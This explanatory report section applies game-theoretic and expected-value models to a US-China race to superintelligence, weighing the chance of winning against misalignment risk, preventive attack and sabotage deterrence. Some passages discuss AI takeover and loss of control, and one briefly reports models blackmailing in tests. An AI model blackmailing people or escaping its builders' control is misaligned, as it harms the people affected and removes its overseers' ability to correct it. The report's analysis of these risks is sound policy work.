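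## How the rival will respond

The comparisons so far have mostly treated China's behaviour as fixed, but China may react to what the United States does. If American developers gain three months by skipping safety work and Chinese developers then do the same, the American lead is no longer than before and both countries' AI is less safe.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which China's response determines whether building superintelligence is safer for America than holding back. The American government expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China can control it. On these figures, a government that cared only about its own survival would build. But if China would build mostly out of fear that America was about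 to, American restraint might lower the 20% to 5%, and holding back would be safer.

### Two dilemmas

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the problem. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would rather show restraint together than race each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the numbers below to describe how supporters of racing see the situation. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

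| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China reasons the same way. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. A promise to hold back would not help by itself, since each side would gain by breaking it.

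Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. These are their numbers, again with the American payoff first (their own table puts the column player's first):

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
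| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. This game has two stable outcomes: both countries hold back, or both race. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria because neither country can gain by changing only its own choice.

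Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The 11% depends heavily on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident in Chinese restraint. Above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides of this debate therefore disagree mainly about whether a country would rather be the only one with superintelligence or have nobody build it. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to bring a serious risk of war, loss of control and the end of democratic checks on whoever runs the AI, so they give racing alone a very low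 value. Someone who expects alignment to be easy and American power to be benign would give it a much higher one.

### How careful the leader can afford to be

A developer in a race can choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

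A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival builds one, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for *enmity*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would give it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, while staying behind would give it (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore gains by overtaking if

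*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e*. It has no reason to go lower, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the rival's is 1.2, so the gap Δ is 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. The leader was always going to win, but it has to take this risk to make overtaking unattractive to the rival. With a gap of 0.6, the risk would be 40%, which supports the argument that a longer lead can make the leader safer.

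Enmity matters as much as the gap, and the illustrative scores in the previous section can be used to measure it. If both governments thought loss of control was three times as bad as the other side's dominance, enmity would be one third, and the leader in the example could choose a safety level of 0.9. If they thought loss of control was only 1.1 times as bad, the risk of disaster would be about two thirds.

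Bova and colleagues show that a promise to share the winnings has the same effect as lower enmity. If the winner gave half its gains to causes that both teams valued as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 would fall to 0.5, and the leader's safety level would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's offers to share the benefits of AI with China might work similarly, but only if Beijing believed them.

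The model's most surprising result is that information can be dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities could be anything from 0 to 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%. If both know everything, it is 42%. (With five teams instead of two, the 42% becomes 67%.)

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability has little reason to cut its safety slightly, because a small cut probably won't change who wins. If teams know they are nearly level, they know a small cut would decide the race, so both are tempted to make one and the leader has to cut safety too. Learning that they are far apart doesn't make anyone safer, since both would have chosen complete safety anyway. But when cutting corners affects the outcome more than skill does and enmity is low, it can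 be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so a team cannot slow down when its rival does or punish a rival for speeding up. They also leave out enmity levels above 1, which would represent teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

### Whether a large enough disaster would stop a race

Three recent models differ on whether a bad enough shared disaster would make both sides stop, mainly because their assumptions differ about how much one side can reduce the danger by holding back.

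*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the last stage of a race, when each side must either deploy its AI or let the other go first. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. Deploying it subtracts 10 from the leader's payoff, a safe deployment adds 100, and a disaster subtracts 1,000 from each side's payoff. The leader can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The follower gets no prize but suffers the same disaster, so it can expect −200. Both sides would rather lead, even though the leader expects a loss. If a disaster subtracted 10,000, the figures would be −1,930 and −2,000, and leading would still be better by 70. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice because both sides suffer it equally, whoever deploys.

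The paper calls this trap the "suicide region". In the example, it covers every prize worth between 12.5 and 262.5. If the loss from a disaster were 10,000, the upper end would rise to about 2,500, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which both sides rush into a losing bet.

The incentive to race is stronger for a side that thinks itself more careful than its rival. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, and its own AI is 80% likely to be safe while its rival's is only 70%, leading is better than letting the rival lead by 170. The advantage would be 70 if both were 70% likely to be safe. The more such a developer fears a disaster, the more it wants to be first. American and Chinese developers could both reason this way, though at most one of them would be right about being safer.

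All this follows from the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting cannot prevent a disaster. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a better deterrent. The assumption is reasonable for the last days of a close race but not for a rival that is still five to nine months behind. The paper allows that a leader could put safety first if it could reliably see that its rival was far from deploying. It also warns that the follower might rush out an unsafe AI in self-defence if it saw the leader nearing success.

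Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a pause does reduce the danger. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure they base on surveys of experts. A state that pauses is less likely to win but never loses control if it does. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and both have a good idea of what superintelligence requires, the formulas in the paper imply the following choices:

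| How bad loss of control is compared with losing the race | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.6 times as bad | Both race |
| Between 2.6 and 9.9 times as bad | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| More than 9.9 times as bad | Both pause, and each would do so even if the other raced |

A joint pause would be stable under only one of the three views scored in the previous section, the view that loss of control is three times as bad as authoritarian dominance. Even then, the two governments would have to trust each other.

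A state with a clear lead has more reason to pause alone. Suppose it would win 88% of the time if both raced, and both sides consider loss of control three times as bad as losing. By the same formulas, the leader should pause even if the follower races. Pausing cuts its chance of winning to 62%, but it also cuts the chance of a disaster from 15% to under 6%. The follower still races, because pausing would leave it with only a 12% chance of winning. A leader that considered loss of control about as bad as losing would not pause on these terms.

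The model behind these results favors a pause because it treats the winner as perfectly safe if it has paused. It also ends the race as soon as anyone builds superintelligence, although the loser might go on to build a less safe system. Two of the model's authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, and cite polls, expert statements and new AI safety institutes. But much of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and a stable pause between equals requires both governments to be worried enough.

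*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster, which would end both companies' profits, grows as the most capable AI gets further ahead of that knowledge.

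Whether two rival companies race depends on how dangerous racing is. They race when the danger is low. When it is high, slowing down together is stable but racing at full speed is not. In between, either can happen. If both companies slow down, each gives up some progress but faces a weaker rival. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up just as much progress without weakening its rival. The danger therefore has to be greater before a company would slow down alone, twice as great in one numerical example.

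Faster safety research also makes pacing easier, because companies that keep in step with it give up less progress. But pacing may not preserve an American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when companies settle into pacing from unequal positions, the follower keeps racing until it has caught up, and only then do both pace.

The models differ in how much one side's restraint reduces the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, restraint doesn't reduce it at all, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while an equal rival races cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%, because the pausing state might still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can remove the danger entirely, because the rival may slow down in response. Whether fear of disaster will restrain China may therefore depend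 on whether China could see an American slowdown and still have time to respond.

This also explains why the models differ on the effect of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot respond to each other, so information only shows them how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can speed up when a rival does, and that prospect discourages cheating. If the safe pace is half of top speed, a company that can hide its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

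A longer lead does not always make restraint easier. Stafford and Trager (2022) found that when the prize is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one bargain they describe, the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The follower can still threaten to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

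### How racing can make a rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and lower two of its payoffs. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety work and makes some of it useless. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage might require a long lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing models or sabotaging data centres.

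With these numbers, racing no longer gains the United States anything if China holds back, since it gets 3 either way. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gives it 1 instead of 0. So if the United States took China's choice as given, it would lose nothing by racing and might gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case rests on their claim that China is much less likely to race if the United States holds back.

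To see how strong this effect must be, suppose that China is 90% likely to race if the United States does. With the revised numbers, racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. Holding back is worth 3 if China also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice if American restraint makes China more than 40% likely to hold back. With the original prisoner's dilemma numbers, that chance would have to exceed 73%. These percentages are only illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their numbers beyond how they rank the outcomes. But restraint can be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma if the other side can see it and responds strongly enough.

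If the United States races to build advanced AI, China might race too, either because it comes to believe that it must to avoid domination or because it concludes, perhaps wrongly, that joint restraint is impossible. A race could then start because each side expected one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no true race to AGI had begun, since researchers still moved between countries and many leading models had openly available weights.

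Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not quantify how strongly China would respond, and their argument applies better to governments than to companies. A Chinese developer that wants to build AGI for profit has no reason to stop just because an American developer has, though it would have fewer new American models to copy. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They think nobody is in that position, but many China hawks believe they are.

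### Preventive attack

A country that is losing a race could also attack the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue that this danger follows from the same assumptions that make racing attractive. If superintelligence would overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China would have to stop the American project before it succeeded. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. It would be gambling that the United States, which also wants to avoid a full nuclear war, would limit its response.

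Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the United States could avoid this danger, but argue that none of them helps the case for racing. If China did not understand what superintelligence could do, it would not be racing to build it. The United States might try to keep its progress secret, but a project this large would be hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

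The threat of attack also complicates the advice to protect American models from theft. China has less reason to attack if its spies can steal the models and keep up. Preventing theft would protect the American lead but make it more alarming to Beijing. Extreme security could also mean putting the whole project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

The likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in a game do not risk their own cities. A real government would have to be confident that its rival was close to a decisive advantage and that an attack could destroy enough of the project to matter. China's official policy is also never to use nuclear weapons first, though its recent nuclear build-up has raised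 doubts about this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that preventive war is more likely if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate others, which is a further drawback of openly seeking supremacy. They also worry about accidental nuclear war. A country that fears AI will undermine its nuclear deterrent may keep its weapons ready to launch at short notice, and faster military decisions leave less time to correct a mistake.

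### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to create stability. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", a counterpart to mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, each major power would be ready to disable any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bombing data centres only as a last resort. No power would make the attempt if it expected its rivals to respond this way.

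In the first payoff table, the threat lowers the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff fell from 4 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma, because a country whose rival held back would get 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. The threat would also work without a treaty and could give researchers more time for safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves further study but see several problems with it. Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but it can't stop researchers from finding more efficient training methods or engineers from designing better chips. Eventually a developer might not need a huge data centre, so deterrence would probably delay superintelligence without preventing it.

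The threat could also escalate into war. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and AI companies may get better at stopping them. If missile strikes were the only sabotage that still worked, a country would have to choose between letting its rival go ahead and bombing a nuclear power. A government that suspected its rival of hiding a project could also mistakenly bomb a data centre that was doing something else.

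Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does. Deterrence by sabotage requires both governments to believe that superintelligence is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and to know roughly which projects would provoke an attack. Which projects would do so keeps changing as AI progresses. A government that did not take the threat seriously could begin one without meaning to start a conflict.

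Lasting deterrence might make misalignment more likely. Each country would want AI that could watch and outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, and training an AI to do this could encourage it to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this adds much risk, since countries would train AI to serve their own interests anyway. They are also unsure whether deterrence or an open race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

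Mutual deterrence works only if China can also disable American projects, so American data centres would have to remain vulnerable. The strict security that Aschenbrenner wants would protect the American lead from theft, but it would also take away China's less violent ways of stopping an American superintelligence.

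## Combining the estimates

A formula can combine the chance of winning, the chance of misalignment and a judgement of how bad authoritarian dominance would be. The calculation below is original to this report and uses made-up probabilities to illustrate how these estimates interact.

Suppose a future in which a democracy builds aligned superintelligence first has a value of 1, loss of control has a value of 0, and authoritarian control of aligned AI has a value of *a*. If *a* is 0.5, authoritarian control is halfway between the other two outcomes, and if *a* is negative, it is worse than loss of control. Let *w* be the chance that the democracy wins and *m* the chance that the winner's AI is misaligned, whoever wins.

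The AI is aligned with probability 1 − *m*. In that case the democracy has built it with probability *w*, which is worth 1, or the authoritarian state has built it with probability 1 − *w*, which is worth *a*. A misaligned AI is worth 0 and adds nothing. The expected value is therefore

(1 − *m*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*), which is the same as (1 − *m*)(*a* + *w*(1 − *a*)).

In the second version, *a* is the value the world gets from aligned AI even if the authoritarian state wins, and *w*(1 − *a*) is the extra value from the democracy's chance of winning. Racing increases only the extra value, but a higher *m* reduces both.

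### How much risk a better chance of winning is worth

Suppose that slowing down gives the democracy a 60% chance of winning, with a 10% chance of misalignment, and that racing raises the chance of winning to 80%. If *a* is 0.5, slowing down is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.72. Racing is worth (1 − *m*) × (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.9 × (1 − *m*). The two are equal when *m* is 0.2, so racing is better only if its chance of misalignment is below 20%.

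| Value of authoritarian control (*a*) | Value of slowing down | Value of racing if the AI is aligned | Racing breaks even at *m* = | Added risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 39 points |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 23 points |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 2 points |

If authoritarian control is valued at −0.5, it is worse than extinction, and racing makes sense even when misalignment is almost as likely as not. Slowing down leaves a 40% chance that the authoritarian state wins, and on this view a misaligned AI would at least prevent that state from ruling.

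At 0, the two disasters are equally bad, so only the chance of an aligned AI in democratic hands matters. Slowing down makes that chance 54%. Racing makes it higher as long as the risk of misalignment is below about a third.

At a value of 0.5, authoritarian control is half as bad as loss of control, so a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning is worth 10 more points of misalignment risk. At 0.9, authoritarian control is a tenth as bad, and the same increase is worth less than 2 points of added risk.

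The three views scored in the earlier comparison of the two disasters correspond to values of about 0.67, 0.11 and −0.56. Racing would break even at a misalignment risk of 16%, 29% and 51% respectively. Two officials who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether a 25% risk was acceptable.

The gain in *w* matters just as much. If China sped up in response and cancelled most of the American gain, so that racing raised the chance of winning to only 65%, the break-even risk at *a* = 0.5 would fall from 20% to 13%.

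A milder view of Chinese rule does not always favour restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that could verify or enforce AI agreements, models two powers that have an agreement and might cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power, winning a race is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so a power gains by cheating only if that chance is above 74%.

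The report concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.5 in its model, the threshold would drop to 61%, because a cheat who lost the race would lose less. A milder defeat favours cheating here because the alternative is an agreement that protects both sides, whereas in the earlier example it favours slowing down, because slowing down makes defeat more likely. The value of winning matters even more. If it were 2 instead of 1.5, with defeat still worth 0, the threshold would be 56%.

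### What a three-month wait has to achieve

The same formula applies to the developer deciding whether to study its odd new model for three months. Suppose waiting lowers the American chance of winning from 80% to 76%, *a* is 0.3, and the risk of misalignment without the wait is 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues use for a state that races.

Going ahead immediately is worth 0.85 × (0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7), or 0.731. Waiting is worth (1 − *m*) × (0.3 + 0.76 × 0.7), or 0.832 × (1 − *m*). Waiting is better if it lowers *m* below about 12%, which means removing roughly a fifth of the risk.

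That is a demanding standard for one study. If a year of safety work would halve the risk, three months would remove only 16% of it and leave *m* at 12.6%, slightly too high to justify the wait. If a year would remove two thirds of the risk, three months would lower *m* to 11.4%, which would be enough to justify the wait.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives a much more hopeful figure. In a scenario fitted to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a developer that put all its compute into safety research would halve the monthly danger from a given model about every 2.9 months. At that rate, a three-month wait would easily be worthwhile. But an ordinary study would use only some of the developer's chips, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

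The higher the total risk, the less of it the study has to remove to justify the wait. If *m* were 50% without the wait, the study would have to remove only 1.7 points, about a thirtieth of the risk. If *m* were 5%, it would have to remove 3.2 points, nearly two thirds. This is because winning is worth less when the winner's AI is more likely to be misaligned, so a developer gives up less by risking its lead.

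The size of the lead also matters. Roussel and colleagues calculate the chance of winning with a curve that is steepest when the two sides are level. On that curve, the loss of lead that lowers an 80% chance to 76% would have these effects from other starting points:

| Chance of winning without the wait | Chance of winning with the wait | Misalignment risk has to fall from 15% to below |
|---|---|---|
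| 50% | 44% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 12% |
| 95% | 94% | 14% |

To justify a three-month wait for a safety study, a developer far ahead needs to remove only about a twentieth of the risk, while one that is level with its rival has to remove more than a third. The claim that a long lead makes caution easier to justify rests on this difference. If the wait lowered the chance of winning from 80% to below 62%, it would be a mistake even if it made the AI perfectly safe.

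In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, law and philosophy scholars Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a close race is instead a reason to cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is killed. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run. If both runners start at the beginning, they should agree to cancel the race. In a close contest, each side is less likely to win than a runner with a large lead would be, and great gains and ruin are both likely, so the race is especially unattractive to a country that dislikes risk.

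Goldstein and Salib's conclusion is compatible with the table because they compare racing with a joint truce, whereas the developer in the example waits alone. But they also argue that small gains are worth least when the sides are level, since each further gain in an AI lead may bring a larger reward than the last, while on Roussel and colleagues' curve small gains are worth most at that point. The curve fits a contest for a single prize, such as a decisive advantage for whoever is first, and Goldstein and Salib's argument fits an economic or military advantage that builds up gradually.

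### When one side is more careless

So far *m* has been the same whoever wins. Let *m*₁ be the chance that the democracy's AI is misaligned and *m*₂ the chance that the authoritarian state's is. The expected value becomes

*w*(1 − *m*₁) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*₂)*a*.

The value of winning is the gain from replacing a certain authoritarian victory with a certain democratic one, or (1 − *m*₁) − (1 − *m*₂)*a*. If *a* is 0.3, winning is worth 0.595 when both risks are 15%, 0.07 when both are 90%, and 0.007 when both are 99%. As both risks approach 100%, the value of winning approaches zero, whatever *a* is.

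A more careless rival usually strengthens the case for a lead. If the rival's risk rises from 15% to 50% while the democracy's stays at 15%, the value of winning rises from 0.595 to 0.70, because a defeat would now end in loss of control about half the time. The effect is greatest for someone who thinks authoritarian rule would be tolerable, since they have the most to lose from the rival's carelessness. It reverses for someone who thinks authoritarian rule would be worse than extinction; with *a* at −0.5, the same change lowers the value of winning from about 1.28 to 1.10.

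A democracy can also be less careful than its authoritarian rival. If racing gave it a 60% risk of misalignment while its rival's risk was 10%, and *a* was 0.5, winning would be worth −0.05, so the world would do slightly better if the authoritarian state won.

### "Better dead than Red"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials could talk themselves into accepting a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. It compares this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. By comparison, Compton's reported risk limit for the atomic bomb was three in a million.

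Taken literally, the slogan means that *a* is negative. But officials could accept a double-digit risk of misalignment without believing it. Suppose that slowing down would cut the risk to 1% rather than 10%, and that racing would still raise the chance of winning from 60% to 80%. Someone who thought authoritarian control was only half as bad as loss of control would then accept a misalignment risk of up to 12% in order to race. Loss of control would have to be more than 60,000 times as bad as defeat for the same improvement in the chance of winning to justify a risk no higher than Compton's limit.

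The greater danger is that several governments might make the same calculation. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "global Russian roulette". If two countries each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one loses control is 36%. Each government might consider its own 20% risk acceptable, even though together they impose a much larger risk on everyone.

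Rendall and colleagues, who quote the same warning, add that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe. The developer with the most optimistic estimate is likely to go first, so the outcome may depend on the least cautious developer rather than the average one.

### War and the cost of delay

Racing could lead to war before anyone built superintelligence. If it added a 5% chance of a war as bad as loss of control, the value of racing would fall by 5%. At *a* = 0.5, the break-even risk of misalignment would drop from 20% to 16%.

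Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the United States and China another reason to fight over it. Slowing down carries some risk of war too, since an American government that saw China pulling ahead might itself consider a strike. The comparison should therefore count only the difference between the risk of war from racing and the risk of war from slowing down.

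The formula also reduces the danger of misalignment to one number, although the danger changes over time. Gan separates *state hazard*, the danger of using a model of a given capability, from *step hazard*, the danger of building a more capable one. State hazard accumulates over time, so a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 11% over a year. Step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes.

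Slowing down therefore prolongs exposure to state hazard without adding to step hazard. If the models already in use carried a 0.5% monthly risk, a three-month wait would add about 1.5 percentage points. The study would then have to reduce the later risk to about 11%, instead of 12%, to be worthwhile.

A longer delay could still reduce the total danger if developers used it well. Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control, a figure from the AI Futures Project. In Gan's alternative, a developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the same path of development up to a year late. Because its compute quadruples in a year, it can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half,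 and use the rest for safety research. In the model, this lowers the chance of losing control to 8%.

With those figures, racing would be worth at most 0.25, even if it guaranteed a democratic victory. If *a* were 0, pacing would be better if it left the democracy at least a 28% chance of winning. If *a* were 0.3, pacing would be better even if the democracy were certain to lose.

These results depend on the risk at full speed being very high and on safety research being productive. Gan finds that no policy could keep both the monthly danger and the delay within their limits if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan also does not model the rival's behaviour, and instead limits the delay to a year. That limit comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead but that its rival would need about a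 year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Delay carries risks even without a rival. Superintelligence might reduce other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, and McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people now alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This is an argument against waiting for decades, whichever country leads. Bostrom still favours a brief pause before full deployment, much like the three-month study.

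### Uncertain and linked estimates

Nobody has a track record of estimating any of these numbers, and modest changes to them can reverse the answer. In the three-month example, suppose waiting lowers the chance of winning by one to ten percentage points and removes 5% to 30% of the misalignment risk. Going ahead is worth 0.731, and waiting could be worth anywhere from 0.05 less to 0.03 more. Better evidence about what the study could find might help a developer choose, but more precise arithmetic would not.

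Using an average for each estimate can also mislead, because the estimates are linked. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, and they argue that such a leap would also make loss of control most likely. If they are right, a lead would matter most when alignment was most likely to fail.

Suppose that fast and gradual progress are equally likely and *a* is 0. With fast progress, racing greatly improves the chance of winning but is very dangerous. With gradual progress, racing doesn't affect who wins and adds little danger.

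| | Slowing down: *w* and *m* | Racing: *w* and *m* | Value of slowing down | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.5 and 0.18 | 0.9 and 0.55 | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Gradual progress | 0.7 and 0.02 | 0.7 and 0.05 | 0.686 | 0.665 |
| Average of the two values | | | 0.548 | 0.535 |
| Value calculated from average *w* and *m* | 0.6 and 0.10 | 0.8 and 0.30 | 0.540 | 0.560 |

Slowing down is better whether or not progress is fast, so it is better overall. Racing looks better if an official averages the probabilities before applying the formula, because the averages don't show that all of racing's extra victories come with fast progress, when the winner loses control of its AI more than half the time.

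## Whether winning means anything if alignment fails

The formula gives no value to cases where a democracy builds superintelligence first and then loses control of it, but a country that measured success by who built it first would count them as victories.

Critics of racing make two claims about how misalignment affects the value of winning. The strong claim is that nobody wins a race to AI that nobody can control, so trying to win makes no sense. Being first matters only because of what the winner can do with its AI, and it can do nothing with an AI it can't control. The weak claim is that winning is worth less the more likely misalignment is.

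The weak claim is hard to dispute. In the earlier calculation, the value of winning fell towards zero as both sides' risk of misalignment approached 100%. The strong claim is that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence, which is true only if alignment is almost certain to fail whoever attempts it. Someone who believes this has no reason to race, even if they think Chinese rule would be worse than extinction, because China could not control its superintelligence either.

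### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark comes close to saying that winning means nothing if alignment fails in *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*, his October 2024 attack on Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks that if the coalition scaled up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety.

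Tegmark's argument depends on his prediction that developers will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He argued that most alignment work only taught language models not to say bad things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with other programs, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan for alignment, because a company with a working plan would want its rivals to have it too. Losing to a rival's aligned AI would be better than losing the Earth to a misaligned one.

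Anthropic has since published some of its methods, including the training that made its models blackmail less often in tests. But Hubinger said in September 2026 that the company had no solution for aligning superintelligence, which supports Tegmark's premise but doesn't make failure nearly certain. Even Christiano, who is very worried, puts the chance of a takeover within three years near 50% if developers take no proactive steps.

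Even if Tegmark is right about how the race ends, it doesn't follow that one country should stop alone. He quotes the computer in the film *WarGames*: "the only winning move is not to play". A reader replied that the winning move is instead agreement. If the US stopped and China kept going, that might only change which country lost control, and when.

### An advantage that makes control harder

Katzke and Futerman reach a narrower conclusion, but one that advocates of racing will find harder to dismiss. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the assumptions behind racing and argues that they are reasons not to race. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is.

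Advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. To provide one, it would have to beat the rival's armed forces and all other advanced AIs, including any plausible alliance of them. An AI only slightly better than its competitors could not do this, so Katzke and Futerman infer that capabilities would have to rise extremely fast. Control is hardest during such a rise, because methods that worked on one model may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones.

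An AI that can defeat the world's strongest militaries can also defeat the country that built it if alignment fails. Nuclear weapons pose no such danger because people have to launch them, whereas much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act on its own. An advocate who expects American AI to overcome China's nuclear deterrent can't also count on the Pentagon to stop that AI if it misbehaves.

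*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also warns that rapid self-improvement could both turn a state's modest lead into a decisive one and severely increase the risk of losing control of AI. The paper cites estimates of how much AI progress results from extra research effort. If those estimates held after AI had fully automated AI research, and nothing else became a bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

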